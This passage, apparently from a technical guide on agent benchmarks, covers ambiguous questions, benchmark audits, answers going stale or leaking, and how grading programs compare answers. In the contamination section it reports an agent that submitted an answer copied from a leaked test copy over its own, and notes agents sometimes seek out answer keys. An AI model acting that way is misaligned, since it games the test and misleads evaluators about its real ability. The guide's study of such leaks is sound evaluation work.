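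In the training set, where only one worker looked at each question, the figure was 47%. Min and colleagues suggest that a single worker misses some answers. Even people who were looking for ambiguity often found different things, and the overlap score between the two workers' lists was 60.8 out of 100. Many ambiguities became visible only after someone read the relevant pages. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out seems clear until the reader learns that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

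Nobody had tried to close those questions. Benchmark writers do try, but ambiguity still gets into their questions in at least five ways.

**Several people or things fit the question.** One searcher asked how many sacks (tackles of the opposing quarterback) Clay Matthews had in his American football career. Clay Matthews Jr. had 69.5, and his son, Clay Matthews III, had 91.5. A writer who is thinking of only one of them has no reason to add "Jr." or "III".

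The answer to a question can change between versions of a page. One searcher asked when the new season of *Family Guy* would come out. A page about the programme might give 25 September 2016 in one version and 1 October 2017 in a later one, because season 16 had replaced season 15 as the newest. Naming the season in the question removes the ambiguity.

In one task from ScienceAgentBench, which tests agents on scientific data analysis, the instructions conflict with the program used to produce the reference answer. The instructions tell the agent to use ecg_1000hz.csv, but the program reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv, so an agent that follows the instructions analyses the wrong file for that answer. Tu and colleagues found this mismatch after several rounds of human review had missed it.

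**The question leaves a convention unstated.** *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks how many matches each football team won "in the 2010 season". European seasons span two calendar years. The agent counted the 2009/10 season and the reference answer used 2010/11, so only about 40% of the values matched.

**A question written backward from its answer may have a second correct answer.** The writer knows that the chosen answer meets the question's conditions but may never have searched for others that do. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 very hard web search questions, was written this way.

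*LakeQA* (2026) describes checks for BrowseComp that mostly concern difficulty. Writers confirmed that a few simple searches did not reveal the answer and that strong models failed, and they added conditions to a question if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. These checks do not show that the answer is unique, and a model that found a second valid answer would have counted as failing.

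*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) found some BrowseComp questions with more than one valid answer or an unclear answer format. It also describes a question with no valid answer. The question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are two people with the same name.

*BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart, looked for second solutions directly. Several AI agents answered 404 difficult questions, and people checked whether any answer that differed from the reference answer also met all the conditions. They rejected 115 questions (28%) and kept 289. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses a similar check, with several models proposing a broad pool of candidates. Its reviewers also visit every page the question writer cited to confirm that the reference answer meets each condition. Models can suggest answers the question writer never considered, but the check can't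 find a second solution that no model proposes.

### What later audits found

Faults often survive the original checks. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of very hard academic questions. Zanoli and colleagues looked at failures on ELT-Bench, where agents build systems that load data and reshape it into tables. The table compares both sets of results with those of two other audits.

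| Benchmark | What the auditors found | Effect of corrections on scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, 102 tasks | 12 faults, which the benchmark's authors confirmed | Up in some cases, down in others | Tu and colleagues |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions | 668 sound as released, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | Up by about 7 to 10 points | Zhai and colleagues |
| ELT-Bench, 81 failed tasks | 67 with at least one benchmark error | From 22.66% to 32.51% for one agent | Zanoli and colleagues |
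| RuleArena Tax, 300 questions | 27 reference answers that ignored a rule in the tax form | A smaller gap between models | Xiao and Cai |

The share of Humanity's Last Exam questions that were wrong may be lower than 73%, because the uncertain group includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle, and the revised group appears to include some in which only the worked solution needed correcting. But where the reviewers changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.44% to 52.48%.

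Most of the faulty answers were simply wrong. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because the two jobs use slightly different calculations on the hardware. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate. Stating in the question whether to ignore hardware effects could also have prevented the dispute.

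Zhai and colleagues used models to help find suspect questions and propose repairs, but experts made the final decisions. If reviewers leaned toward answers that models tend to give, the tested models may have benefited. That could explain part of the gain, but probably not most of it, because a model can't get credit for a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong.

The ELT-Bench results need similar care, because 55 of the 67 tasks with a benchmark error also contained a genuine mistake by the agent. The grading program compares columns of data. Zanoli and colleagues traced 218 of the 660 mismatched columns to the benchmark. The grader had rejected correct output in 156 of these, mostly because of its form. Another 32 had ambiguous descriptions, and the other 30 had reference values that the auditors could not derive from any reasonable reading.

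One of those 30 columns was supposed to mark posts by a website's "most influential" user. The reference values matched only if "most influential" meant having a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranked 306th, although some users had scores above 87,000. Zanoli and colleagues asked three data engineers to work out all 30 columns independently. On average, any two engineers agreed on 57.8% of the columns, and all three got different results on six. The researchers removed the columns because they had no reliable answers to replace the reference values.

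They deliberately left the 32 ambiguous descriptions alone, so none of the rise in the score came from resolving ambiguity. They argue that agents should be able to handle unclear instructions. That skill is useful, but a grader that accepts only one reading can't measure it well. For example, an agent passes if it happens to choose the 2010/11 season but fails if it chooses 2009/10, even if it clearly explains its choice.

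Models can do some of this auditing. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference program, grading script and software setup, and prompts it to find contradictions between them. They tried it on 50 BixBench tasks in which experts had corrected 24 faults. The best single model identified 13 of the faults exactly, and five models together identified 20, for less than $15. All five models also detected the two missing samples that the experts had overlooked.

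The five models produced 383 findings in total, including duplicates, and 272 of these didn't match a known fault. The researchers reviewed those 272 in under an hour and identified five more tasks or groups of findings that probably pointed to real inconsistencies. BenchGuard is therefore better suited to finding questions for experts to check than to deciding which questions to remove.

Some faults can be found without solving the tasks. Xiao and Cai searched PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether a sequence of actions breaks a policy, and found 279 groups of identical inputs with different reference answers. One version of the test set has 60 such groups, so any system that always gives the same answer to the same input will disagree with at least 61 reference answers. The search can't show which answers are wrong, but it takes very little compute.

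### Several solvers and a judge

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process for scientific data analysis. A model writes a question, prepares the data files and calculates a reference answer. Three separate runs then attempt the question without seeing that answer, and a program checks whether their results match it exactly.

A model judge next reads the question, the data, the reference answer and the full record of each run. It decides whether the question has only one correct answer. If a run failed, it also decides whether the question was ambiguous or the solver made a mistake. If the question is sound, the judge rates it easy when all three runs succeed, moderate when some do and hard when none do. The system revises any question that isn't both sound and hard, for up to ten rounds.

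Looking for questions that every run fails is risky because a wrong reference answer produces the same result as a hard question. Only the judge separates the two, and in this system the same model writes the questions, solves them and acts as judge. If the model makes an unstated assumption when writing a question, it may make the same assumption when judging.

One biology question, which involves counting molecules by the short genetic tags attached to them, shows how difficult the judge's job can be. In the first version, the solver could just count the distinct tags. The revised version added reading errors to some of the tags, and the solver counted the damaged tags as extra molecules in all three runs. That was a mistake, but the question has only one right answer if the accepted ways of correcting such errors all give the same count. The repeated mistake also shows that getting the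 same answer several times is poor evidence that the answer is right.

Newer models' scores provide an independent check on the reference answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on the biology questions that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, so few of them can have reference answers that a good solver would not reach. The best score on the biology questions that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote was 81%, so more of those could be faulty.

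Kim and colleagues also had two models rate the questions from 1 to 5 on whether they had an unambiguous answer that someone could check. In materials science, an existing benchmark made by people averaged 4.76, compared with 3.49 for Claude's questions and 3.93 for GPT's. The generated questions had higher overall ratings only because they were rated more useful and better suited to agents. In the other two fields, biology and clinical imaging, the generated questions were rated clearer. They cost about $22 to $114 each, so automation is not necessarily cheaper than two hours of an annotator's time.

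### Telling an ambiguous question from a hard one

The way a solver reached a different answer usually shows whether it made a mistake or the question was at fault, which a low success rate can't show. The small model that got GAIA's acne question wrong had not checked the enrolment figure, so the mistake was its own. But the agent that counted wins in the 2009/10 football season had followed its instructions, so the fault was in the question.

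The following procedure combines the checks described above:

1. **Get independent answers.** Give the question, without its reference answer, to at least two people who didn't help write it. Runs of models from different developers can supplement them. Ask the people to note their sources and any choice that the wording left to them.
2. **Look for second solutions.** If the question was built backward from its answer, do this even if everyone agrees. Collect other candidates from several models and check each one against every condition.
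3. **Find where the paths separate.** When an answer differs, compare the solver's steps with the writer's and identify the first choice they made differently.
4. **Test that choice against the wording.** If the solver broke a condition or misread a source, the question may just be hard. If the solver's answer meets every condition, the question is ambiguous, even if only one person read it that way.
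5. **Suspect the reference answer too.** If the solvers agree with each other but not with the writer, recalculate the reference answer by a different method. Rerunning the original code will only repeat its errors.
6. **Trace questions that nobody solves.** Have someone follow the writer's evidence from the question to the answer. The question is hard but sound if the wording settles every choice and the sources are accessible.
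7. **Repair and retest.** Add the words that rule out the other reading, then use new solvers, because the previous ones now know what the writer meant. If careful people still disagree, remove the question or leave it out of the score.

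## Answers that go out of date or leak

A question can pass every check before release and still become a poor test later. The world or the web may change so that the reference answer is wrong or agents can no longer find it. The answer may also leak, letting agents give it without doing any research.

### How long answers stay correct

Yoran and colleagues sorted AssistantBench's 214 tasks by how soon their answers might change.

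| How long the answer should last | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely, because the question includes a date | 43.5% | The Vanguard fund with the highest percentage increase between 2013 and 2023 |
| Very likely a few years | 15.4% | The park with a playground closest to the Rockefeller Archeological Museum |
| Probably a year, but perhaps not much longer | 41.1% | Business details, such as a gym's class schedule |

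The benchmark appeared in 2024, so the 88 or so tasks in the last row are now older than their authors planned for. Many of the answers may still be right, since a gym can keep the same schedule for years, but anyone who runs the test now should recheck them first.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 23 AssistantBench runs recorded as failures. In five of them (22%), the task was broken. The causes included search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHAs, which are tests that keep out automated visitors. One agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. The runs came from a collection published in 2025, so some tasks had stopped working within a year or so of release.

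The 22% is a share of 23 failed runs, not of all tasks, and with so few runs the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%. The causes matter more than the exact figure. Yoran and colleagues had estimated how long the answers would stay correct, but these agents couldn't reach the pages that might have contained the answers, so adding a date to the question would not have helped. An agent with a different search tool might have succeeded, so whether a task is sound can depend on which agent is being tested.

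### Keeping a question answerable

Test makers can either test agents on a fixed copy of part of the web or keep revising the test as the web changes. Only the second approach requires agents to handle fresh information.

| Remedy | Main cost | Does the agent need fresh information? |
|---|---|---|
| Put a date in the question | Some source has to keep the old facts available | No |
| Save copies of the source pages | The agent has to search the copies, not the live web | No |
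| Supply a fixed document collection | Hundreds of hours of checking, and some lost questions | No |
| Rebuild websites in several past versions | Someone has to program each version | No |
| Update the answers every month | Repeated research, and scores that differ by month | Yes |
| Write new questions about recent events | A new set of questions every few months | Yes |

Adding a date constraint to a question is the easiest way to keep its answer from going out of date. But as the dated fact gets older, each new model is more likely to have seen it in training.

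Saved pages let a tester confirm later that a reference answer was right when the writer recorded it. They help the agent only if it searches them. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on 232 questions by having them search a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, which has about 6.1 million articles.

*BrowseComp-Plus* supplies a collection of 100,195 web documents for questions from BrowseComp. The original benchmark had only questions and answers, so the researchers first gave both to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find pages that supported each clue. The model returned no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the cited pages, in some cases because the model had made up the address.

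Fourteen university students then checked the other 1,005 questions. They marked the passages that supported each clue and searched for more evidence where it was missing. This took over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question, and left 830 questions. To make searching harder, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for these, and added the resulting pages to the collection. The final collection has an average of six supporting documents and 76 distracting ones per question.

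The fixed collection lets testers measure how much the search tool contributes. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, an older method that ranks documents by matching words, and 70.1% with a newer search model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On the live web, a search company can change its ranking at any time, and a tester could mistake the effect for a change in the agent.

One drawback is that a third of the original questions are gone, and those that remain may favour facts that o3 could find. The agent also no longer has to notice when a page is out of date or a newer source has replaced an older one. Researchers can, however, make the collection much larger. CORE runs the same kind of test with 553 million documents from a web collection that other researchers built independently of the benchmark.

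*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests whether agents can cope when websites change. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that use Internet Archive snapshots to recreate the designs of different periods. The search box may be at the bottom of the page in one version and behind an icon in another. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every version, so a lower score on one version must come from the design. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to these changes.

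This is a good way to study redesigns, but the facts on these sites never change. The versions of each site take up little space because they share one lightweight program. The copy of Wikipedia in WebArena, an older test with simulated websites, takes up 89 GB by itself.

GISA instead updates the answers to the 150 questions in its live set every month. The other 223 questions are in a stable set. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much work the updates take, but it must be considerable. The live set includes 105 tables, and if these are as long as GISA's average table, someone has to recheck nearly 5,000 entries every month. A fair comparison between two agents also requires running both in the same month, because a new agent can't be tested on the web as it was six months ago.

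*LiveBrowseComp* replaces the questions themselves. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. They removed facts that might still change during that time, such as box-office totals and league standings. They also archive snapshots of the benchmark so that others can repeat their tests. But once the facts are no longer new, the questions become an ordinary fixed set.

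### Why short answers are easy to memorise and find

Contamination means an agent has access to test answers, either through its training data or during the run. Short answers are especially vulnerable to both kinds.

A model that has seen a question and its answer in training only has to reproduce a few words, and a string match gives full credit however the agent got them. A long report would take much more memorising, and a reader might notice that it did not follow from the agent's research.

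Short answers are also easy to find once someone has published them. The details that limit a question to one answer make its wording distinctive, so a search for that wording tends to lead to any page that reprints the question, often with the answer beside it. A loosely worded question would match many unrelated pages, none with an official answer.

A model can also know an answer without ever having seen the test. LiveBrowseComp tested six models without tools on questions from four benchmarks, including GAIA and BrowseComp. The models answered between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, averaging 38.9%. These percentages are on the high side because a question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right. The paper also acknowledges that a correct answer without tools doesn't prove memorisation. But the effect on a test of searching is similar either way, because the model can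 answer without searching.

Another of their experiments suggests that subtracting the score without tools from the score with search is too simple a measure of searching ability. They removed every document that supported an answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let agents search what was left. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without any tools. So the agents often failed to give answers that they could have produced from memory.

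*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents mostly search to confirm their own guesses. More than half of the agents' searches started from an idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. But an agent that finds no support for a guess may be right to withhold it, even though the benchmark gives no credit for doing so.

On the new questions, every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions probably aren't much harder to research. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last of the eleven on BrowseComp to sixth on the new questions.

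### Answers found during a run

Several researchers have counted how often agents find test answers while searching.

| Agent and test | Leaks found | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Perplexity agents, Humanity's Last Exam | About 3.4% of questions | Accuracy on leaked questions fell by about 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face | Han and colleagues |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, MedMCQA | About 24% of questions | 97.5% correct when the agent found the answer, 84.4% when it found only a link to test material | Wang and colleagues |
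| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | 11 of 1,266 questions | Score corrected from 86.81% to 86.57% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 11 of 1,266 questions | Score corrected from 82.62% to 82.07% | Anthropic |

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the pages that Perplexity's agents retrieved included Hugging Face copies of three benchmarks. In one run, the agent worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, found a different answer in an uploaded copy of the test, and submitted that one instead.

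Losing 15 points on 3.4% of the questions would lower the overall score by only about half a point. Han and colleagues point out that this can still matter when the leading models have similar scores. Their count is probably too low, because they only flagged web addresses that contained "huggingface" and the name of the benchmark. When they limited searches to pages older than the benchmark, scores fell on two of the three tests. Some of that drop may come from blocking leaks on other sites, and some from losing useful newer pages.

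The leak rate depends on the age of the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six medical benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. MedMCQA leaked most. It is an older test based on exam questions that many websites have copied. On the newer MedXpertQA, the agent found the answer to fewer than 1% of the questions. It got 73% of the main group of these right, compared with 44% of the questions where it had found only a link to test material. The main group has only 22 questions, and the leaked questions may have been easier anyway.

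The leak rate also depends on the agent, so one agent's rate is weak evidence of another's. Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers to under 3% of the questions in MedQA, another medical test. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions that Wang and colleagues sampled.

Most of these leaks came up in ordinary searches, but agents have also sometimes gone looking for a test's answer key.

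Testers also have to decide how to score a leaked question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two methods. For the multi-agent version, Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 flagged questions, and the system still answered eight correctly. For the single-agent version, it simply marked three flagged answers wrong. Marking all 11 wrong for the multi-agent version would have lowered its score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24, so this quicker method can penalise an agent for answers it could have found without the leak. The gap would have been smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered only five of its 11 flagged questions correctly when they were rerun, Anthropic reports.

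### Defences and their limits

Withholding the answers works well for GAIA as long as nobody publishes their own, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing the reference answers.

Weaker restrictions often fail to prevent leaks. Humanity's Last Exam requires people to request access to its files on Hugging Face and includes a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps AI developers find test material and remove it from their training data. Han and colleagues found that other users had uploaded copies without the access restriction, and that some had removed the canary string.

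A tester can give the search tool a list of sites to block, but the list only covers known leaks, so someone also has to check what the agent read. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked pages in both its search tool and the tool that opens pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read every transcript and flagged possible leaks, which people reviewed. An improved check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

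Automatic checks miss some leaks. On one medical test where people had labelled the leaks, the model that Wang and colleagues used caught 83% of them, with no false alarms. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing search records so that others can look for leaks. Han and colleagues recommend this too, but warn that the records can spread the test material further. A tester could reduce this risk by sharing the records only on request or by removing the questions and answers first.

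To remove questions that a model can answer without search, Zhu and colleagues gave GISA's candidate questions to DeepSeek-V3.2 with its search and reasoning modes turned off, and dropped any that it answered perfectly. This filter catches questions about short, well-known facts. It is much less strict when the answer is a table with dozens of entries, because a model could get nearly all of them right and the question would still be kept. The filter also reflects what one model could answer at one time.

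The results for Kimi K2.5, the newest model Zhu and colleagues tested, may show that this check is becoming less effective. Kimi got 41 of 223 stable questions (18.39%) completely right but only 17 of 150 live ones (11.33%), while Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant difference. They suspect that Kimi's more recent training data contained some of the stable answers. That is plausible, but with so few questions, a gap of this size could just barely be due to chance.

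A tester can keep such questions and label them instead of removing them. Yoran and colleagues call an AssistantBench task easy if two models without web access both score at least half marks on it. People do ask about well-known facts, so including these questions keeps the test closer to real use, and the labels let readers see the scores for harder tasks separately.

### A maintenance schedule

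The intervals below are rules of thumb. A test about prices or sports results will need more frequent checks than one about history.

- **Before release:** Give every question a date for its next check, based on how soon its answer could change. Save a copy of each source page. Run several recent models without tools, and remove or label the questions they get right. Keep some answers private.
- **Before each run:** Try a few simple searches with the agent's own tools to make sure that they work and don't hit a CAPTCHA. Update the list of blocked pages. Record the date, the search tool and the version of the test.
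- **After each run:** Search the pages the agent read for the wording of the questions and the name of the benchmark. If a leak turns up, block the page and run the question again. Read some of the failed runs to see whether the agent could reach the source.
- **Every month:** Recheck the answers to live questions. Keep the old answers with their dates, so that a late regrade uses the answer that was right on the day of the run.
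- **Every three months:** Use a program to open every source page and report any that have disappeared or changed. Search the web for the exact wording of a sample of questions, and ask websites to remove copies that include answers.
- **Every year:** Have someone solve again all the questions whose answers were only likely to last a year. Run the newest models without tools and compare the results with last year's. If they have risen a lot, replace the questions that the models now know.
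- **After any correction:** Release a new version number and regrade stored runs where possible. If a question has changed, run the agents on it again, because their old answers were to a different question.

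## Writing the program that compares answers

A sound question with a current reference answer still needs a program that recognises a correct response. The program works through five steps:

1. Extract the answer from the agent's final response.
2. Decide what type of answer to expect, such as a number, a piece of text or a list.
3. Normalise both answers.
4. Compare them.
5. Turn the result into a score.

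### Extracting the answer

For GAIA, the tester needs code that finds the "FINAL ANSWER" marker and keeps the text after it. A response can contain the marker more than once, for example if the agent repeats the instructions while planning or corrects itself, so using the last one is safest. The code should also flag any response without a marker. If it compares the whole response instead, exact match will almost certainly fail, and substring match may accept a name that the agent only mentioned in passing.

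The scoring function that Hugging Face hosts for GAIA takes an answer already extracted from the agent's response. Two teams can use this function on the same responses and get different scores if one team's extraction code accepts "Final answer - 90" and the other's doesn't. Anyone who publishes a score should publish the extraction code with it.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that existing extraction code often relies on a format the question never mentions. They recommend stating every such requirement in the task, and they count an agent's ignoring a stated format as a real failure. This is fair when other software has to process the answer, but a person reading the reply would hardly care about the format.

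Another option is to ask the agent for a structured record, so the program doesn't have to search for the start of the answer. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a revised edition of the WebArena benchmark, requires the agent to return JSON (a text format with named fields). The fields record the type of work the agent did, whether it succeeded, the data it retrieved and any error.

The field that states the type of work also prevents some false positives. In the original WebArena, an agent that was supposed to retrieve data could pass some tasks just by opening the right page. The new edition fails that agent unless it also reports a retrieval. An agent that finds the right answer but writes invalid JSON also fails, though ServiceNow reports that modern models rarely have trouble with the format.

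### Detecting the type

GAIA's program infers the answer's type from the reference answer. If the reference answer converts to a number, the program compares numbers. Otherwise, if it contains a comma or semicolon, the program compares lists. It compares anything else as text, so the type of comparison depends on how the annotator wrote the reference answer.

This causes a problem with the question about two astronauts, whose reference answer is "White; 5876". As Mialon and colleagues print it, the question includes an instruction to use commas as thousands separators in the number of minutes, so an agent that follows it will write "White; 5,876". The 2024 version of the program splits answers at commas as well as semicolons, so it finds three items instead of two and marks that response wrong, but it accepts "White; 5876" from an agent that ignores the instruction.

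Small differences in how a reference answer is stored can also change which answers the program accepts. The same paper prints the answer to a question about fast-food sales as $89706.00. This causes no trouble if the answer is stored as a number, without the dollar sign. If the dollar sign were included, the program would treat the answer as text and remove the decimal point before comparing, so it would reject "89706" and accept "897060.0", which is ten times too large.

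The program can also treat codes and a few words as numbers. It converts a US postal code such as 02138 to 2138, so an answer without the zero would pass. Python, the language the program uses, accepts the word "infinity" as a number, and the program assigns infinity to any answer it can't convert. If a reference answer were "Infinity", the program would accept "London". This will affect few questions, but storing the type next to each reference answer prevents all errors of this kind.

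### Normalising both answers

For text answers, GAIA's program converts capitals to lowercase and removes all spaces and ordinary punctuation. According to a comment in the code, removing spaces lets "sea gull" match "seagull". Removing punctuation is riskier because C++ and C# both become "c", so the program would accept one when the correct answer is the other.

The program keeps punctuation inside lists. "St. Louis" and "St Louis" therefore match as single answers but not as items in a list.

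If the comparison program doesn't remove accents, it treats "São Paulo" and "Sao Paulo" as different answers. Ishmam and Marino remove them in TimeWarp, their test with several versions of each website. They also convert typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, reduce repeated spaces to one, and strip Markdown formatting. They strip punctuation only from the edges of an answer, so decimal points and hyphens inside it stay in place.

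GAIA's instructions prevent some formatting differences before the program compares answers. The agent must leave out articles and avoid abbreviations, for example in city names. It must also write digits "in plain text", which could mean either "7" or "seven", and the text comparison treats those as different answers.

ServiceNow normalises by data type, with separate rules for dates, currency, web addresses and coordinates. In one example, an agent reports the number of orders in "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The program converts these to full lower-case names, so they match the reference answer. It also saves the values from before and after normalisation, so a tester can see why two answers matched.

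Before adding a rule, the writer should check whether it could make two different answers to the same question identical. For example, removing plus signs is harmless in a question about cities, but in one about programming languages it would turn "C++" into "C".

### Exact match, substring match and word F1

WebArena compares text in three ways. Its exact_match function requires the whole response to match the reference answer, must_include accepts any response that contains the reference answer, and fuzzy_match uses a model to judge the response.

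Word F1, which AssistantBench uses for text, gives a score between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of words in the agent's answer that also appear in the reference answer. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that the agent's answer contains. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, defines F1 as the harmonic mean of the two:

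F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Saint Petersburg" and three agents give the answers below. All three methods ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Substring match | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg | Yes | Fail | Fail | 0.50 |
| Saint Petersburg, Russia | Yes | Fail | Pass | 0.80 |
| not Saint Petersburg but Moscow | No | Fail | Pass | 0.57 |

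"St. Petersburg" shares one word with the reference answer. Each answer has two words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2. The three-word answer "Saint Petersburg, Russia" contains both reference words, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. The five-word answer about Moscow also contains both, so precision is 2/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57.

The wrong answer therefore scores higher than a correct abbreviation. No pass mark fixes this, because any mark low enough to accept "St. Petersburg" also accepts Moscow. Word F1 gives every word equal weight, so "not" counts no more than any other word even though it reverses the meaning. "Saint Petersburg, Florida" would score 0.80, the same as the Russian city.

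The writer can easily fix the two mistakes exact match makes here by storing "St. Petersburg", "Saint Petersburg, Russia" and "St. Petersburg, Russia" as accepted alternatives. Exact match then grades all three answers correctly. This works well for names, which have a limited number of common forms, but badly for answers that people can phrase in many ways.

Some testers use a model to judge answers that fail exact match. *test_gaia_eval*, a set of software tests from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, includes a case in which "The capital is Paris, France" fails exact match against "Paris" and the judge then accepts it.

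### TimeWarp's five functions

Ishmam and Marino grade TimeWarp with five functions, which they adapted from WebArena's:

| Function | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| exact_match | Equal the reference answer after normalisation |
| must_include | Contain a given phrase |
| must_exclude | Not contain a given phrase |
| number_match | Give the right number |
| list_match | Give the right items, in order or in any order |

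The task writer picks one or more functions, and an answer has to satisfy all of them. Text functions alone grade 156 of the 231 goals, number_match grades 39, list_match grades 26, and another eight goals combine text with a number or a list. Together, the functions cover 229 goals (99.1%). The remaining two need a subjective comparison, which a model judge makes.

Both phrase functions look for whole words, because a plain substring match would find "10" inside "100" and accept an answer ten times too large. For yes-or-no questions, the writer can limit the check to the first sentence, so that a "yes" in the explanation doesn't count. The writer can also list several accepted answers or describe a text pattern to match.

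The must_exclude function can reject the answer about Moscow if the writer thinks to exclude that word, but it would then also reject the correct answer "Saint Petersburg, not Moscow". Ishmam and Marino searched their whole set for this kind of error.

To check the functions, they graded 768 runs from a GPT-5 agent with both the functions and a GPT-5.1 judge. The two methods agreed on all but one run (99.87%). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons.

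The judge accepted 757 of the 768 runs, or 98.57%. A program that accepted every answer would have agreed with the judge almost as often as the functions did, and only 11 runs tested whether the functions could reject a wrong answer. The agent had also received the expected outcome and a plan that people had corrected, so its answers were probably worded much like the reference answers. Another agent might phrase a correct answer in a way the functions don't recognise. The runs came from the training tasks, which are 128 goals in six versions each, so the figure doesn't cover the other 103 goals.

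A function that agrees with the judge may still disagree with people. A separate check compared the judge with a person on 200 runs, and they agreed on 98.5%, but nobody reports a similar comparison between people and the functions. In a smaller set of examples, the judge rejected three correct confirmation codes because they were in a different order from the reference answer, although the task hadn't asked for an order. If a function had made the same mistake, the two methods would have agreed and both been wrong.

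### Numbers, tolerance and partial credit

A program first has to recognise the number. Unlike GAIA's, TimeWarp's program understands "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen".

Converting an answer to a number can discard information the question requires. The ice cream question requires a plus or minus sign, and its reference answer is +4.6. GAIA's program converts this to 4.6, so an agent that answers 4.6 passes without saying whether the pint is above or below the standard.

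Both programs then require the numbers to be equal, although TimeWarp lets the writer set a tolerance. In the earlier example with five ages, the reference answer was 17.08, so an agent that returned the unrounded 17.0783 would fail under exact comparison. A tolerance of 0.005 would let it pass.

A tolerance can be a fixed amount or a percentage. For one TimeWarp question about the difference between two city populations, the reference answer is "Around 2.5 million". The judge accepted 2,533,124 (1.3% away) and 2.55 million (2% away) and rejected 2 million (20% away), so a tolerance of 5% would have given the same verdicts.

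The same 5% would be far too loose for a year. If the correct answer is 1969, it would accept any year from 1871 to 2067. A tolerance also has to be smaller than the gap between the correct answer and any likely wrong one.

Yoran and colleagues give partial credit instead. AssistantBench scores a number by the ratio between the agent's answer and the reference answer:

score = max(0, 1 − log(larger / smaller))

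An exact answer has a ratio of 1 and scores 1. An answer that is twice the reference answer gets the same score as one that is half of it. The formula doesn't work if either the answer or the reference answer is zero, so the program needs a separate rule for that case.

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but it describes the score as reaching zero once the answer is an order of magnitude away, which implies base 10. An answer of 150 against a reference answer of 100 then scores 1 − log₁₀(1.5), or 0.82. Python's standard log function uses the natural logarithm, so typing in the formula as printed would give 0.59, and the score would reach zero once the answer was off by a factor of about 2.72. A benchmark that uses this formula should therefore state the base.

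Ratios suit prices and populations, where a close answer is useful. For instance, Yoran and colleagues ask how much someone saved by buying a season pass to an amusement park. The answer is $55, but an answer of $50 would still be of some help. Ratios don't suit years, because an agent that dated the first Moon landing to 1996 instead of 1969 would score 0.99 with either base.

The 2024 results show how much partial credit can change a comparison. The systems below all used GPT-4 Turbo, so their scores are only of historical interest.

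| System | Tasks answered | Score with partial credit | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without web access | 89.5% | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| Web agent (SeePlanAct) | 35.9% | 11.1 | 5.5 |

The model without web access scored 11.1 points higher than the web agent with partial credit, but only 2.8 points higher under exact match. It answered nearly every task, often from invented facts, and a plausible guess can earn points when the program gives credit for close answers. Of the tasks each system answered, the web agent got about 15% exactly right and the model about 9%.

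Some of the difference between the two scoring methods must come from correct answers written in a different form, which partial credit rightly rewards. The totals don't separate these answers from near misses. Reporting both scores still gives readers a sense of how much of a result depends on credit for close matches, and reporting the share of tasks answered helps them spot a system that guesses.

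### Sets, lists and tables

GISA's questions may ask for a set, a list or a table, and each of these needs its own comparison.

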